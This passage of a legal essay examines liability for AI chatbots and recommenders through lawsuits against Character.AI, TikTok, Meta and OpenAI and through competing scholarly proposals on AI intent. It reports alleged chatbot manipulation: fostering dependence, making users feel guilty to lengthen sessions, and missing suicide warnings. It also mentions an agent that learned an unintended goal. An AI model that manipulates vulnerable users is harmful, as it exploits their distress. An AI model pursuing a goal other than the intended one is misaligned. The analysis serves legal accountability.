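American lawsuits about chatbots and social media seldom depend on whether the software intended anything. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. She alleges that the company designed the system to prolong conversations, and that it failed to direct him to help or trigger effective safety measures when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression. In 2025 the court let the case continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to Gervais and Nay, the judge considered how the product behaved and whether the company should have foreseen emotional dependence, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

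In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court considered who had acted when TikTok's algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a user. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive conduct, so the company could not rely on the law that protects platforms from liability for what others post. Critics of machine intent had worried that companies would defend themselves by attributing such acts to the machine, but here the court attributed the recommendation to the company. It did not have to decide why the algorithm recommended the video.

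In 2023, more than thirty states jointly sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They allege that Meta built features to keep young people on its platforms for longer, knew from its own research that these features could harm them, and misled the public about the danger. Meta disputes this. The states don't have to prove what a ranking algorithm learned if they can show what managers read and how they responded.

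Matthew and Maria Raine made similar claims when they sued OpenAI in 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son's suicide. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, and that its systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The first allegation concerns purpose and the second concerns knowledge, so a court could accept either without the other. An automatic flag doesn't prove that an employee knew about the messages, so the Raines' lawyers would have to link the flags to an employee's knowledge or argue that the company should have had someone read them.

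Many such complaints allege that the company designed its product to maximise engagement. This alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because it is equally true of an app that keeps people by being useful. Plaintiffs have a much stronger case if they can show that the feature that harmed someone also raised engagement, and did so through the dependence or distress it caused.

### Intent for some purposes and not others

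Gervais and Nay think courts should be willing to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. There are precedents in other areas of law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, or by combining what several employees knew.

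They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chooses its own means without human control.
- **Persistence:** whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Context:** whether the company deploys it where the risks are high, for instance with children or in healthcare.

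A system could meet the standard for an injury claim but not the standard for a criminal charge. In either case, people and companies remain responsible, and Gervais and Nay reject proposals to make AI systems legal persons.

Autonomy and persistence are the kind of evidence that the behavioural test and the intentional stance also use. Opacity is not evidence of intent, because a recommender that chose posts by an undisclosed coin toss would be opaque, but we would have no reason to think it was trying to do anything. Gervais and Nay include opacity because otherwise a company could escape liability by building something nobody can explain. That is a good reason to move the burden of proof to the company, but it would be clearer to say so than to call the conduct intentional. Context is not evidence of intent either, since the presence of children makes manipulation worse but doesn't make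 it more deliberate.

Gervais and Nay also overstate their case about chatbots built to maximise session time. They say that if such a chatbot succeeds by exploiting emotional vulnerability, the resulting harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". But the goal was longer sessions. Exploiting loneliness may have been a means to it, and the user's later depression may have been a side effect that made her less likely to return. A company can be liable for all of this, even though only some of it served the system's goal.

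In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the assumption that AI programs have no intentions. They worry that if liability depends on intent, people could escape it by using software in place of a human being. They propose objective standards instead. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can drop intent and require reasonable care or even impose strict liability, which requires no fault. The people who design, deploy and use the program must meet the standard because the program acts for them.

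The two proposals would often lead to the same verdict, because Gervais and Nay also rely heavily on foreseeability. They differ most where a legal rule requires intent. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the system's behaviour was purposeful enough to satisfy the rule, while Ayres and Balkin would apply an objective standard instead. For injuries to users, objective standards seem simpler and fairer, since it makes little difference to the woman with the companion chatbot whether it made her feel guilty as a strategy or out of habit. But punishment should depend on whether a company made a careless mistake or found a profitable way of exploiting people and kept using it, and objective standards don't distinguish between the two.

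### What incentive evidence could prove

Evidence about incentives includes the training objective, the metrics a company uses to choose between versions of a system, and test results. Its value depends on what the law requires.

| Legal question | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company intend the influence? | A launch review that credits a version's success to users' guilt | Whether the people who approved the launch had read it |
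| Was it reckless? | Dated test results, followed by months of training on the same objective | Whether the risk was justifiable |
| Was it negligent, or the design defective? | Published findings about similar objectives, and tests of a safer one | Whether the influence caused this person's injury |
| Did the system use purposefully manipulative techniques under the AI Act? | Retraining that removes the reward for changing people and makes the technique disappear | Whether the technique distorted a decision and caused significant harm |
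| Should a court treat the system's conduct as intentional? | New tactics after the company blocks old ones | Who should pay |

The training objective by itself is the weakest evidence of what a company intended. It shows what the company chose to reward, which may be enough to make some harms foreseeable, but a system can learn something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past its coin. The measures a company uses to choose between versions are often better evidence of its purpose. If the needy chatbot scored higher than the warm one and the company chose it without asking why, the company selected for making users feel guilty without intending to, and negligence is the natural charge. An email that explained the result and recommended more of the same would be evidence of intent.

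Tests can also show that a safer design was available. American courts often judge a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If a company's own tests showed, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, that a cruder rule gets almost as many clicks, the company would find it hard to argue that its business depended on the harmful version. If the tests showed a large loss of engagement, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the company could at least argue about the cost of the safer design.

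A rule that punishes companies for what they knew gives them a reason to avoid testing their systems for manipulation. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly solves this problem, but it applies only to people who already suspect something. A duty to test is a better solution. The Commission's exception for incidental effects works a little like such a duty, because a company can rely on it only if it has taken appropriate measures.

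Much of this evidence will exist only if companies keep it. An expert can't trace a chatbot's guilt-tripping to training for user retention without the chatbot's earlier versions and instructions. Gervais and Nay recommend that regulators require logs, version control and reviews after incidents, and that courts be able to draw conclusions against a company that controlled a system but can't reconstruct what the system did.
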